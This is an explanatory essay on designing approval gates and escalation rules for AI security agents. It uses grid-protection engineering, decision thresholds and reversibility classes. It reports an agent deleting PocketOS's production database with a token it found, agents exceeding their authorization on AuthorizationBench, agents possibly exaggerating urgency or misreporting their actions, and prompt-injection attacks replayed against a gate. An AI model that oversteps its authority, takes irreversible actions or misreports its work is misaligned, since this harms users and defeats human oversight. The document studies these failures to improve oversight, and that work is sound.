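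In Wald's method, the investigator sets the boundaries by choosing which error rates to tolerate. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) assigns a penalty to each wrong action and each further observation, then derives the best rule for when to stop observing. The agent's problem has the same form, and its penalty for each observation is the data lost while making it.

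Suppose nobody is answering the phone and the odds of a break-in are even. Each minute, the agent checks the logs for a clue that appears in two thirds of minutes during a theft and one third of minutes during a harmless backup. A minute with the clue doubles the odds, and a minute without it halves them. In a real theft, the odds double about once every three minutes on average. The agent doesn't need a lower boundary at which to stop watching, because continuing to watch a harmless backup does no harm.

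If the agent isolates the server at once, its expected loss is $100,000. If it waits until the odds of theft reach 4 to 1, a real theft will take six minutes on average to reach that threshold and cost $60,000. A harmless backup has a one in four chance of reaching it and causing a false trip. The expected loss is $30,000 from delay plus $25,000 from false trips, or $55,000. Waiting for odds of 8 to 1 would be slightly worse, at $57,500, because the added delay would cost more than the agent would save by having fewer false trips.

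If the data loss cost $40,000 a minute, even waiting for odds of 2 to 1 would raise the expected loss to $110,000, so the agent should isolate the server immediately. The agent has the same evidence in both cases, so one that always investigates for a set time before acting will wait too long in some emergencies and not long enough in others.

Wald's test assumes that one explanation has been true since the first observation. But when an agent guards a server for months, a break-in can start at any time. If the agent added up the evidence from the beginning, scoring +1 for each minute with the clue and −1 for each minute without it, a harmless week would leave the total about 3,360 below zero. If a theft then began, the total would take another week to return to zero.

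A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. Its inventor, the statistician E. S. Page, designed it to detect a change in a stream of data. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as:

W_n = max(W_(n−1) + ℓ(X_n), 0)

W_n is the running total after observation n. ℓ(X_n) is the logarithm of the ratio of that observation's probability after the change to its probability before. It is positive when the observation fits a break-in better and negative when it fits normal activity better. The method raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

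Xie and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with simulated data whose average rises slightly after the 500th observation, too little to see in a plot. CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later with a threshold of 2. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make it respond sooner to a real change, but it then raises a false alarm at observation 112, well before the average rises.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that false alarms are usually measured by the average time until one occurs when nothing has changed. A company might require that its agent isolate the server needlessly no more than once a year. In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result of its kind. When false alarms are that rare, the delay grows only with the logarithm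 of the time between them. With the clue in the logs, making false alarms ten times rarer would add about ten minutes to detection, or $100,000 at the original rate of loss.

These methods require knowing how often the clue appears in real thefts, and a retailer with hardly any confirmed break-ins can only guess. The simple versions also assume independent observations, but a backup that looks suspicious in one minute will probably look suspicious in the next. The agent would do better to use the wait for a different kind of check, such as looking up who owns the unfamiliar address.

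### When a person cannot answer in time

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes five criteria for how far a company should automate a security action. Consequence is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong. Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action. Time-criticality compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. Verifiability is whether the agent's judgement can be checked independently, preferably without relying on a similar AI model. Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence what the agent sees, or whether the action affects the security system itself.

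Ghanem measures time-criticality by dividing the decision window by the time the reviewer needs. If the result is below one, a person cannot approve each action in time. The company can then either let the agent act within limits someone has authorized beforehand, while a person supervises and can stop it, or not let the agent take the action at all. Ghanem thinks that requiring approval anyway would be "theatre" and that people would eventually remove the requirement because it got in the way.

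Ghanem doesn't give a formula for the decision window, but we can use the longest worthwhile wait, which was 20 minutes for isolating the payment server at a probability of 0.50. If the engineer needs five minutes to answer and review the evidence, the ratio of the window to the engineer's time is 4, and the agent should ask. If the engineer needs an hour, the ratio is one third, and the wait is too long. The engineer's time has to include waking up and logging in, which at 3:10 a.m. may take longer than the review.

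Lack of time does not by itself justify acting without approval. Under Ghanem's rules, an agent may isolate a live server without approval only if the company has a tested, automatic way to restore it. The agent may not take an action outside its authorized limits without approval, even when there is no time to ask. This would normally rule out wiping the server in an emergency.

The expected-loss formula is more permissive. If the wait would be an hour, it allows the agent to wipe the server whenever the estimated probability of a break-in is above 77%. But the agent's estimate may be far too high. If the true probability were only 22%, wiping the server would have an expected loss of $1.56 million, compared with $132,000 for waiting an hour.

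Ghanem's stricter rule would hurt the company if wiping the server were the only way to stop the theft, but isolating it works just as fast and does a tenth as much harm if the agent is wrong. Once the server is isolated, waiting for permission to wipe it does hardly any harm, so D is close to zero and the threshold for wiping it without permission is close to one. Urgency can therefore justify the least damaging action that stops the loss, but not a more damaging one.

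Ghanem proposes the framework but reports no experiment. The framework lets each company decide what counts as a high or low score on each criterion, so a company could classify too many decisions as urgent.

### Can an agent exaggerate the urgency?

An agent that estimates its own deadline could use that estimate to avoid asking a human. By claiming that an answer would take three hours instead of two minutes, it would lower the threshold for isolating the server from 0.91 to 0.10 without any new evidence of a break-in. It could do this without meaning to deceive anyone if training that rewards only finished tasks had taught it to see most delays as unacceptable, or if an attacker faked an emergency to provoke it.

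A company can reduce this risk by measuring response times and setting the expected wait in advance. Ghanem recommends comparing the median review time with the decision window and tracking how many requests are waiting. The company could then store the expected wait for each hour of the day in the software that controls the approval gate, where the agent cannot change it. Similarly, an engineer sets a relay's TMS before any fault occurs, and the relay supplies only the measured current.

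When losses build up at a steady rate, the expected harm from waiting depends on the average response time, so the median can be misleading. If the engineer answers in five minutes on nine nights out of ten and in two hours on the tenth, the median is five minutes but the average is 16.5. Using the median would set the threshold for isolating the server at 0.80 instead of about 0.55, so the agent would wait too often. A time limit on each call would still avoid most of the damage from the slow nights.

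Fixing the response time determines only part of D, because the agent may also exaggerate how fast the harm is growing. The company can limit this exaggeration too, by counting outgoing data with a separate network device and deciding in advance what each stolen record would cost. Measuring whether the outgoing data contains card numbers at all is harder. The agent still has to judge from that whether the threat is real, and it can get this wrong.

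The company can also use measured response times to see how slow answers lead to mistaken isolations. If the engineer takes an hour on average, the agent should isolate the server once the chance of a break-in reaches 25%, and up to three quarters of the isolations at that threshold will be mistakes. If the company pays for a night shift that answers in five minutes, the threshold rises to 80%, and a person can decide most of the doubtful cases.

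## Can the action be undone, and by whom?

Isolating the payment server by mistake costs the retailer $200,000 in sales only if the server stays cut off all night. If those sales are spread evenly over eight hours, and the on-call engineer answers after an hour and can reconnect the server at once, a mistake costs $25,000. Isolating the server immediately loses that $25,000 whether or not the threat is real, while waiting an hour risks $600,000 worth of card numbers. The agent should therefore isolate the server if the chance of a break-in is above 25,000 / 600,000, or about 4%. If only a specialist who arrives in the morning can reconnect it, the threshold goes back up to 25%, even though the evidence and the action are the same.

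### Reclosing and lockout

Power engineers have automated much of the work of reconnecting a line after a relay disconnects it. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* explains that most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning or a passing branch starts an arc, a current flowing through the air, and the arc usually dies once the line has no power. The equipment waits for this before it reconnects the line, typically for 0.2 to 2 seconds in fast schemes and 10 to 180 seconds in delayed ones. If the relay trips again after the last permitted attempt, the equipment locks out, meaning it stops trying to reconnect the line, and the control-room operators know that somebody has to find the fault.

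At the first trip, the equipment can't distinguish a passing fault from a fallen conductor, but after two failed attempts to reclose the breaker, a fallen conductor is much more likely. If someone closes the breaker by hand after maintenance and the relay trips it immediately, ABB recommends no automatic reclosing, because the fault is probably permanent.

An agent could similarly isolate the payment server for ten minutes, reconnect it, and see whether the traffic to the unfamiliar address resumes. But an intruder, unlike a short circuit, may notice the disconnection and pause the transfer for a while, or copy the data faster once the connection returns. Automatic reconnection is better suited to problems that resolve on their own, such as a sudden overload.

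The British power cut of 9 August 2019 included a quick automatic reconnection and a lockout that needed a person. According to the grid operator ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), lightning struck a line north of London at 4:52 p.m. Breakers disconnected the line within 74 milliseconds, and it reclosed automatically about 20 seconds later. But several power sources had dropped out at almost the same moment. The grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz (cycles per second), fell to 48.8, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, who all had power again within 45 minutes.

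Some of the trains took much longer, as the Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, describes in its *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). Protective software shut down 29 trains within a fifth of a second of the frequency falling below 49 hertz. The frequency stayed below that level for only about 33 seconds, but drivers could restart just seven of the trains. The other 22 each needed a technician to connect a laptop, and the operator had only 18 technicians to send at first. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported 371 cancelled rail services and 220 partly cancelled ones in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

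The seven trains had an older version of the software, which let a driver clear the lockout by resetting the battery. Siemens, the manufacturer, was concerned that a driver who didn't know why the train had shut down might restore power to a damaged component and start a fire. The newer version therefore required a technician to examine the train before the lockout could be cleared after any of a list of serious conditions, which included low supply frequency.

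This was a mistake, as Siemens later accepted. The Office of Rail and Road explains that the shutdown prevented electrical interference with the signals, which was a risk only while the frequency was abnormal. The trains could therefore have restarted themselves once the frequency recovered. The Office also points out that most permanent lockouts come from a fault in one train, while a drop in frequency affects every train with the same software at once. Ofgem concludes that an automatic reset would have avoided the disruption to the operator's services. The operator's chief operating officer told The Register (2020) that Siemens had since modified all the trains so that none needed a technician to restart.

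Siemens was right that an uninformed person may undo a justified shutdown. If an agent suspends an employee's account because a thief seems to be using it, the thief may call the help desk and ask for access back, so only someone who has seen the evidence should be able to lift the suspension. If the agent suspends the account because the login service is sending garbled data, access can return automatically when the service recovers. The designer therefore has to choose between manual and automatic reset for each cause of suspension.

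### Five classes of reversibility

An approval gate needs some way to tell whether anyone can undo an action. Waghmare and Sufi propose five Reversibility Classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Can someone undo it? | Example from their registry | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes | Reading a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Saving a change in a code repository | Act, then notify |
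| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for it | Overwriting database records without a saved copy | Never act alone |

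An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever takes the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

Wiping the payment server would be R4 if the server holds the only copy of some records. Isolating it would be R3, because R3 covers every change to a system's availability. The suggested policy would make the agent ask before isolating the server, even though the engineer can reconnect it in minutes and the card numbers are leaking while the agent waits. A company that used the classes alone would therefore ignore the harm caused by delay. Waghmare and Sufi say that the classes do not replace a judgement of how severe the harm would be, and they acknowledge that R3 mixes two different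 things.

Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a registry that classifies 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. These labels are cautious because they are based on the broadest effect each tool can have, but specific rules lower the class for some narrower uses.

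The labels are drafts, and the evidence for them is weak. Sufi, one of the paper's authors, reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of suggestions from an AI model. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the registry, while 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. The right answers depend on how a company has set up its systems, so a company can't safely copy the labels from a shared list.

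To see how the classes would work as a gate, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two existing tests. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 of those successes to a particular action. Their gate would have paused all 29 actions for approval. A simpler rule, based on whether a call reads or writes, would have stopped 18 of them.

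The other 11 all involved visits to web pages. An agent can leak data through a visit by putting the data in the address it requests. So once an agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send information outside as R4, unless the company has approved the destination. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The improvement therefore came from the rule about disclosure, and the five classes contributed nothing to it.

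The gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more times than the simpler rule. Both totals are high. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption. The replay can't show whether people would have answered the requests carefully, or what the agents would have done after a refusal.

### Why a saved copy is sometimes not enough

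Suppose an agent saves a copy of a shared document at 9:00 and then makes a bad edit. At 9:10, a colleague adds a paragraph. At 9:20, somebody notices the bad edit and restores the 9:00 copy. This removes the bad edit but also deletes the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a small file. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's later work every time. Another procedure compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's edit. This worked whenever the colleague had changed a different paragraph. When both had changed the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged, and a person would have to resolve the conflict.

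The same thing happened in a database when an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted the row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have shown a perfect recovery. For the retailer, restoring last night's payment records at noon would erase the morning's payments. An action that the agent could reverse exactly after a minute may be much harder to reverse after a day, and its class should then change.

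An undo command may also fail in ways its designer didn't expect. The registry had listed saving a change in a code repository as R1, but during a merge, the documented undo lost the record of that merge. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An owner can find such failures only by testing the recovery before an agent depends on it.

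A backup copy can't undo a disclosure. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company, it may be able to delete the message, but the recipient may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, and they don't let a company use a backup to justify a lower class.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to allow a development that would permanently change a natural area while its benefits and costs were still uncertain. According to *Metis AI* (Li, 2026), their answer was that keeping the ability to choose differently later has a positive value if new information may arrive. They called this quasi-option value, and an irreversible action gives it up. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, showing that a decision-maker who treats the average of uncertain outcomes as certain will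 choose the irreversible option too often.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a set of records is corrupt. Deleting the records gains 100 if they are corrupt, because other programs stop using them, and loses 200 if they are sound. Keeping them gains nothing. Deleting them now has an expected value of:

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

The agent could also wait a day, at a cost of 10, and learn the truth. It would then delete the records only if they were corrupt:

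0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 10 = 60

Deleting now is better than never deleting, but waiting is better than deleting now by 50. The chance to learn is worth 60 on average, because it avoids a loss of 200 three times in ten, and the agent gives up 10 to get it.

Being able to wait also raises the threshold. If the agent must delete now or never, it should delete if the probability is above 200 / (200 + 100), or 67%. If it can wait a day and learn the truth, it should delete now only if the probability is above 95%. The 95% comes from the threshold for asking a human, (F − c) / (F + D), with F at 200, c at 10 and D at zero.

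Waiting is still worth 34 even if the day's check gives the right answer only 80% of the time. But if the check could never change the decision, the agent would lose 10 by waiting.

Li concludes that AI systems designed to maximise expected value have a built-in bias towards irreversible action, because they treat each decision as a single calculation. The example supports only the narrower claim that an agent will delete too early if it considers just deleting and keeping. An agent that also considers waiting avoids this mistake with the same expected-value arithmetic, so the bias comes from leaving out that option, which a developer can add.

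Waiting can also close off choices, so the rule of waiting when in doubt is sound only if the situation won't change in the meantime. Suppose that corrupt records would overwrite good ones during the day, and that this would cause a further loss of 80 if the records were in fact corrupt. Waiting would then be worth 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4, and deleting now, at 10, would be better. Irreversibility alone can't settle such a case, because both choices may do permanent damage. The same is true of the payment server, where the retailer can replace the lost sales more easily than it can retrieve the stolen card numbers.

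### What made recovery possible in two deletions

On 24 April 2026 (the AI Incident Database's date), an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to run their bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using the coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment when the agent ran into a problem with a password or key. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent Railway, the company that hosted the data, a single request that deleted the volume in nine seconds.

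The volume held the live data and, according to Crane, the backups, so both disappeared. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Crane and Railway's chief executive making contact, according to both of them. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion was R3 in the Reversibility Classes because a full record existed, but neither the agent nor its owner could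 restore it without Railway's help. Arranging that help took more than a day, and by then the rental companies had already lost their Saturday morning.

Much of the danger came from Railway deleting a volume immediately when a program sent the request directly, while a person who deleted one on the website had 48 hours to undo it. Another customer had lost a volume through a direct request on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave direct requests the same 48-hour delay and delayed the deletion of backups. An agent that made the same mistake now would do much less damage.

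Railway confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete the volume. Crane is the only source for what the agent was doing beforehand and for the published "confession", in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The agent wrote the confession after the deletion, in answer to a question, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Crane says that all of Railway's tokens carried full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

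The second case may not have involved an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4 investigated and concluded that the cause was human error and no AI was involved.

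According to both accounts, the edit was lost, and TV4 says a backup had failed. Nobody could restore the edit, but the raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again with months of work. The premiere moved from November to 2027. A working backup would have mattered more than whether a person or an agent caused the loss.

### Holding actions

Railway's delayed deletion is an example of a holding action. As Abdelwahab describes it, the software calculates when the deletion should happen and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion. The volume appears gone to the person or agent who requested the deletion, but the data remains until the delay ends.

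An agent can take several other holding actions. It can take a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state, before it changes anything. It can quarantine a suspicious file by moving it to a place where no program can open it. It can suspend an account, which blocks the user but keeps the data and permissions that deleting the account would erase.

In the example of the corrupt records, quarantine is better than either deleting or waiting. It stops other programs from using the records, so it gains 100 if they are corrupt. If they are sound, the agent only has to move them back. If that means a loss of 5, quarantining them now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 5 = 68.5, compared with 60 for waiting and 10 for deleting. The agent can still delete the records later if they prove to be corrupt.

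A snapshot protects against a mistaken change, but it doesn't stop an intruder. It also doesn't help if the agent deletes it. PocketOS had snapshots, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted. Waghmare and Sufi require software to confirm that the earlier state has been saved before the agent acts. If the copy fails, the software must treat the action as its original, riskier class. A company should also keep the copies where the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them.

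Quarantine and suspension are also disruptive. Suspending the engineer's account during a break-in could lock out the one person able to respond. A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in that time, which is less likely if the agent reports its work as successful. None of these steps can recall data that has already left. If the agent blocks the unfamiliar address on the payment server, an intruder may switch to another one, and the agent then still has to decide whether to isolate the server.

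### A budget for irreversible actions

An agent can also do serious damage through a long series of small steps. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget for military AI agents, which limits the total. Each tool call a gets a score ι(a) between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is, and the software adds up the scores:

I_C(t) = ι(a_1) + ι(a_2) + … + ι(a_t)

When the total I_C reaches a budget I_B set by the commander, the agent must pause until a human authorises it to continue. The agent must also present its planned series of calls beforehand, with the share of the budget they would use. If a company gave its agent a budget of 5 and scored the deletion of an old log file at 0.1, the agent would have to pause after deleting 50 files. A person approving the deletions one at a time would not have found any of them alarming.

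The budget wouldn't have stopped PocketOS's agent, because deleting a database and all its backups in one request could score at most 1, well within a budget of 5. A company would need a separate limit on any single action, such as a rule that the agent must ask before any call scored above 0.5. Even that rule depends on accurate scores. By its own later account, PocketOS's agent had assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, so it might have scored the deletion very low if it had done the scoring itself.

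Adding the scores also assumes that the damage from each action doesn't depend on earlier actions. Suppose a file has one backup. Deleting either one alone would earn a low score because the other still exists, but deleting both is irreversible. The software would have to raise the score of the second deletion after the first, which requires a record of which copies depend on each other.

An exhausted budget can also cause a missed trip. If an agent uses up its allowance on routine cleanup and a break-in then starts at 3 a.m., it will have to stop and ask a human before responding. A company could keep a reserve for emergencies, but it would have to define what counts as one, and an agent may exaggerate the urgency to get access.

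Sahoo illustrates the idea with a hypothetical mission. Eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each, and the group has a shared budget of 25. If five drones use their full budgets, nothing is left for the other three, even if one of them is the best placed to act.

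## Who should act first when several systems see the same trouble?

A company with several agents needs a rule for which of them acts first, as do drones that share a budget. When the payment-server agent notices the outgoing data at 3:10 a.m., so might an agent that manages the retailer's whole network and another that watches all its systems for break-ins. If each takes its strongest action, they will block the unfamiliar address, isolate the server and cut the company off from the internet, when blocking the address might have been enough.

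A short circuit creates the same problem on the grid. It lowers the voltage and raises the current over a wide area, so many relays detect it at once, but only the breakers around the faulty line should open. Engineers therefore set each relay to estimate its distance from the fault and to wait longer before tripping if the fault is farther away.

### How a relay measures distance

Price (2013), in *Line Distance Protection Fundamentals*, explains that a distance relay uses both voltage and current to determine whether a fault is within its zone. Dividing one by the other gives the impedance, which is how strongly a circuit opposes alternating current:

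Z = V / I

In a solid short circuit, almost all the impedance between the relay and the fault comes from the wire, and each kilometre of wire adds about the same amount. Suppose a line has 0.3 ohms per kilometre, and the relay measures 54,000 volts and 2,000 amperes. Dividing voltage by current gives 27 ohms, so the fault is 90 kilometres away. If fewer generators were running, the voltage and current at the relay would both be lower, but their ratio would still be 27 ohms. An overcurrent relay, which measures only current, would respond as if the fault were farther away.

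The relay compares this impedance with three overlapping zones. The reaches and zone 2 delay below are typical values from *Transmission Line Setting Calculations* (Thompson and Heidfeld, 2015). The zone 3 delay comes from *Case Study* (Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at two American utilities and a relay manufacturer.

| Zone | Typical reach | Setting on a 100 km line | Deliberate delay |
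|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–90% of the line | 24 ohms (80 km) | None |
| 2 | 120–150% of the line | 36 ohms (120 km) | 0.3–0.4 seconds |
| 3 | 200% of the line or more | 60 ohms (200 km) | 0.75–1.5 seconds |

Zone 1 stops short of the end of the line because the measurement is never exact. The relay trips immediately, with no chance to correct an error, so its reach must not extend into the next line. Zone 2 covers the remaining 20 kilometres and slightly more, so that a small error can't leave a gap. Zone 3 is a backup for failures at the next station. It reaches so far that a heavy load can resemble a distant fault, and the resulting trips helped spread the 2003 blackout.

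Each end of the line has a relay. For the fault at 90 kilometres, the near relay measures 27 ohms, which is in its zone 2, and starts its timer. The far relay is 10 kilometres from the fault. It measures 3 ohms, well inside its zone 1, and trips at once. Current still reaches the fault from the near end, so the near relay also trips after its delay of 0.3–0.4 seconds.

A fault 10 kilometres into the next line would measure 33 ohms at the near relay, which is also in zone 2. This time, the relay at the start of the next line trips at once and the current stops, so the near relay's timer resets and the healthy 100-kilometre line stays in service. The near relay's measurement isn't precise enough to show which line a fault is on when it is close to the end of the first line, but waiting shows whether another relay has cleared it.

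Even 0.3 seconds can be too long near a power station, where generators may fall out of step after half that time. Thompson and Heidfeld describe two ways for the relays at either end of a line to avoid this wait by signalling each other. In a permissive scheme, the near relay trips immediately if the far relay confirms that the fault is on the line between them. In a blocking scheme, the near relay waits one or two cycles of the alternating current, about 0.02–0.03 seconds, and trips unless it receives a blocking signal from the far relay. If the communication channel fails, the permissive scheme loses its speed, while the blocking scheme may trip a healthy line. A company faces the same choice when it decides whether an agent should treat a colleague's silence as a refusal or as permission.

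### When a breaker sticks

Suppose the far relay signals its breaker to open for the fault at 90 kilometres, but the breaker jams. Most utilities have breaker-failure protection for this. The relay's signal also starts a timer, and if current is still flowing through the breaker when the timer runs out, the protection opens the neighbouring breakers at the same station. In one common layout that Mulawarman and colleagues describe, one stuck breaker causes four others to open. This clears the fault but also cuts the supply through the rest of the station.

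If that protection fails too, relays at the far ends of the other lines into the station have to act. On another 100-kilometre line, the relay would be 110 kilometres from the fault and should measure 33 ohms, which is within its zone 2. But other lines also feed the fault through the station, and the relay measures only the current in its own line. If the other lines together supply twice as much current as the relay's line, the last 10 kilometres carry three times the current the relay measures, so that stretch adds 9 ohms to its measurement instead of 3. The relay then measures 39 ohms, which is beyond zone 2, and waits for the zone 3 delay. A distant backup therefore acts later and has less accurate information about the trouble.

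Another disadvantage of a relay at a remote station is that it receives no signal when the local relay commands its breaker to open, as Whittaker, Mulawarman and colleagues point out in *Summary of Revision, IEEE C37.119-2016, Guide for Breaker Failure Protection*. Breaker-failure protection receives that signal directly, so it can act after 6 to 12 cycles, or 0.1–0.2 seconds. It can also send a second command to the same breaker before opening any others. This "re-trip" helps when the breaker works but a loose wire stopped the original command, or when someone testing the equipment has started the timer by mistake.

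The coordination interval is the delay between the primary device's turn and the backup's. It has to cover the time the primary device needs to finish, the time needed to confirm the result, and a margin. Xcel Energy, a utility, sets its breaker-failure timer to twice the breaker's opening time plus 1 cycle, which is 7 cycles for a breaker that opens in 3. Great River Energy, another utility, adds together the opening time, the time the current detector needs to reset, and a margin of 4 to 8 cycles. If the detector resets in 1 cycle, the timer for the same breaker is set to between 8 and 12 cycles.

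Zone 2 has to wait while the next relay tries to clear the fault. According to Thompson and Heidfeld, a delay of 8 to 12 cycles is enough if that relay clears it normally, but 18 to 24 are needed if its breaker fails and the neighbouring breakers have to open. With the shorter delay, the near relay might disconnect a healthy line while the breaker-failure protection was still working. Where the zone 2s of the two relays overlap, the engineer must either shorten the reach or add another 8 to 12 cycles. Until the fault is cleared, it damages equipment, endangers anyone nearby and lowers customers' voltage.

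On 13 July 2019, a failure of this kind blacked out part of Manhattan. T&D World reports that neither the primary nor the backup relays at a substation on West 65th Street isolated a faulty 13,000-volt cable. Equipment at a larger substation on West 49th Street isolated it instead, according to the Associated Press (2019). That stopped the fault but left about 72,000 customers without power, some for about five hours. The utility, Con Edison (2019), traced the failure to a flawed connection between some of the sensors and the relays. A second relay is little help if its readings are also wrong, and the same is true of a second agent that reads the same tampered logs as the first.

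### Giving the nearest agent the first turn

Among agents, the nearest is the one that has the best evidence about the trouble and can stop it with the least disruption. The retailer could let the payment-server agent block the unfamiliar address immediately. If card data was still leaving two minutes later, the network agent would isolate the server. The agent that watches the whole company would cut the internet connection only if both earlier steps had failed and ten minutes had passed.

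The two minutes can be calculated the same way as a breaker-failure timer. If the block takes 30 seconds to take effect and the agent needs a minute to check that the traffic has stopped, the remaining 30 seconds are margin. Suppose the block works in 95% of break-ins and a thief takes $10,000 worth of data a minute. When the block fails, the wait costs $20,000, which averages $1,000 per break-in. If the network agent didn't wait, it would isolate the server needlessly in 95% of break-ins, losing $200,000 in sales each time, or an average of $190,000 per break-in.

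Wider actions should have longer delays because they do more harm when they are mistaken. The longest worthwhile wait for a person's answer grows in proportion to the cost of a false trip. At a probability of 0.50, that wait was 20 minutes for isolating the server. If cutting off the whole company by mistake costs $1 million, five times as much as isolating the server by mistake, the wait at the same probability is 100 minutes.

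A person can also act first. If an engineer is already working on the server when the alert appears, the agent should give them a minute or two, since they may know about the contractor's backup. If the engineer is asleep, waiting only adds to the loss, so the length of the wait should depend on who is on duty.

The backup also needs to know what the first agent has tried. Without a shared record, the network agent, like the remote relay, has to wait long enough for the slowest case. A shared record lets it start its timer when the first agent acts, and ask for the block to be repeated before it isolates anything. It should still measure the outgoing traffic itself, because agents sometimes report that they held back when they had acted. Breaker-failure protection likewise checks the current instead of assuming that the breaker opened.

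### Trouble outside the agent's scope

An agent may be the first to notice trouble in a system that its users never authorised it to touch. Grid companies have had to decide how to handle this because their lines also supply substations owned by others. Both utilities described by Mulawarman and colleagues deliberately do not set their line relays to back up these substations. A substation owner that wants the line to trip when the substation's equipment fails must install the communication equipment and send the signal.

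Under this policy, if the substation's switch fails and the owner has arranged no signal, a fault in the transformer may continue until it grows into a fault on the line. Great River Energy has had one such case, which took minutes to clear. It now offers owners a cheaper signal over its existing control network. The signal can take up to 15 seconds, which is very slow for a relay but much better than letting the transformer burn.

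Elsewhere on the grid, companies back up each other's equipment. When a company's backup protection operates for trouble on another owner's equipment, the North American standard *PRC-004-6* requires the company to notify that owner. Even then, a remote relay opens the breaker on its own line and doesn't open breakers in the neighbour's substation.

An agent can follow the same principle. Suppose the retailer's agent notices that a supplier's server is sending infected files. It can refuse files from that server, because the connection belongs to the retailer, and it should warn the supplier at once. It should not log in with an old password and shut the server down, even if it is right about the infection. The supplier may already be dealing with the problem, or may know that the server also runs something more important. If the supplier would want such help when nobody answers, it can authorise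 specific actions beforehand.

Keeping silent would be a mistake too. An agent that isn't allowed to act on another system can still have standing permission to contact that system's owner, and a false warning usually takes at most a few minutes of somebody's time.

### How well do agents keep to their scope?

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, a test of 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task comes with a list of actions that the user has not authorised. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's private code on the forum from the user's account. In every task, the forbidden actions are technically possible, but the agent can finish without them.

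Researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% between the 24 configurations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate did not correlate with how often a configuration completed its tasks, so a company can't use an agent's success rate to predict whether it will stay within its scope.

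Some of the tasks place an urgent or tempting item next to the agent's assigned material, much like the supplier's infected server. In matched pairs of tasks, agents took unauthorised actions in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures such as this, compared with 17.6% when an outsider had planted malicious instructions. Filters that look only for attacks would miss many of the cases caused by ordinary pressures.

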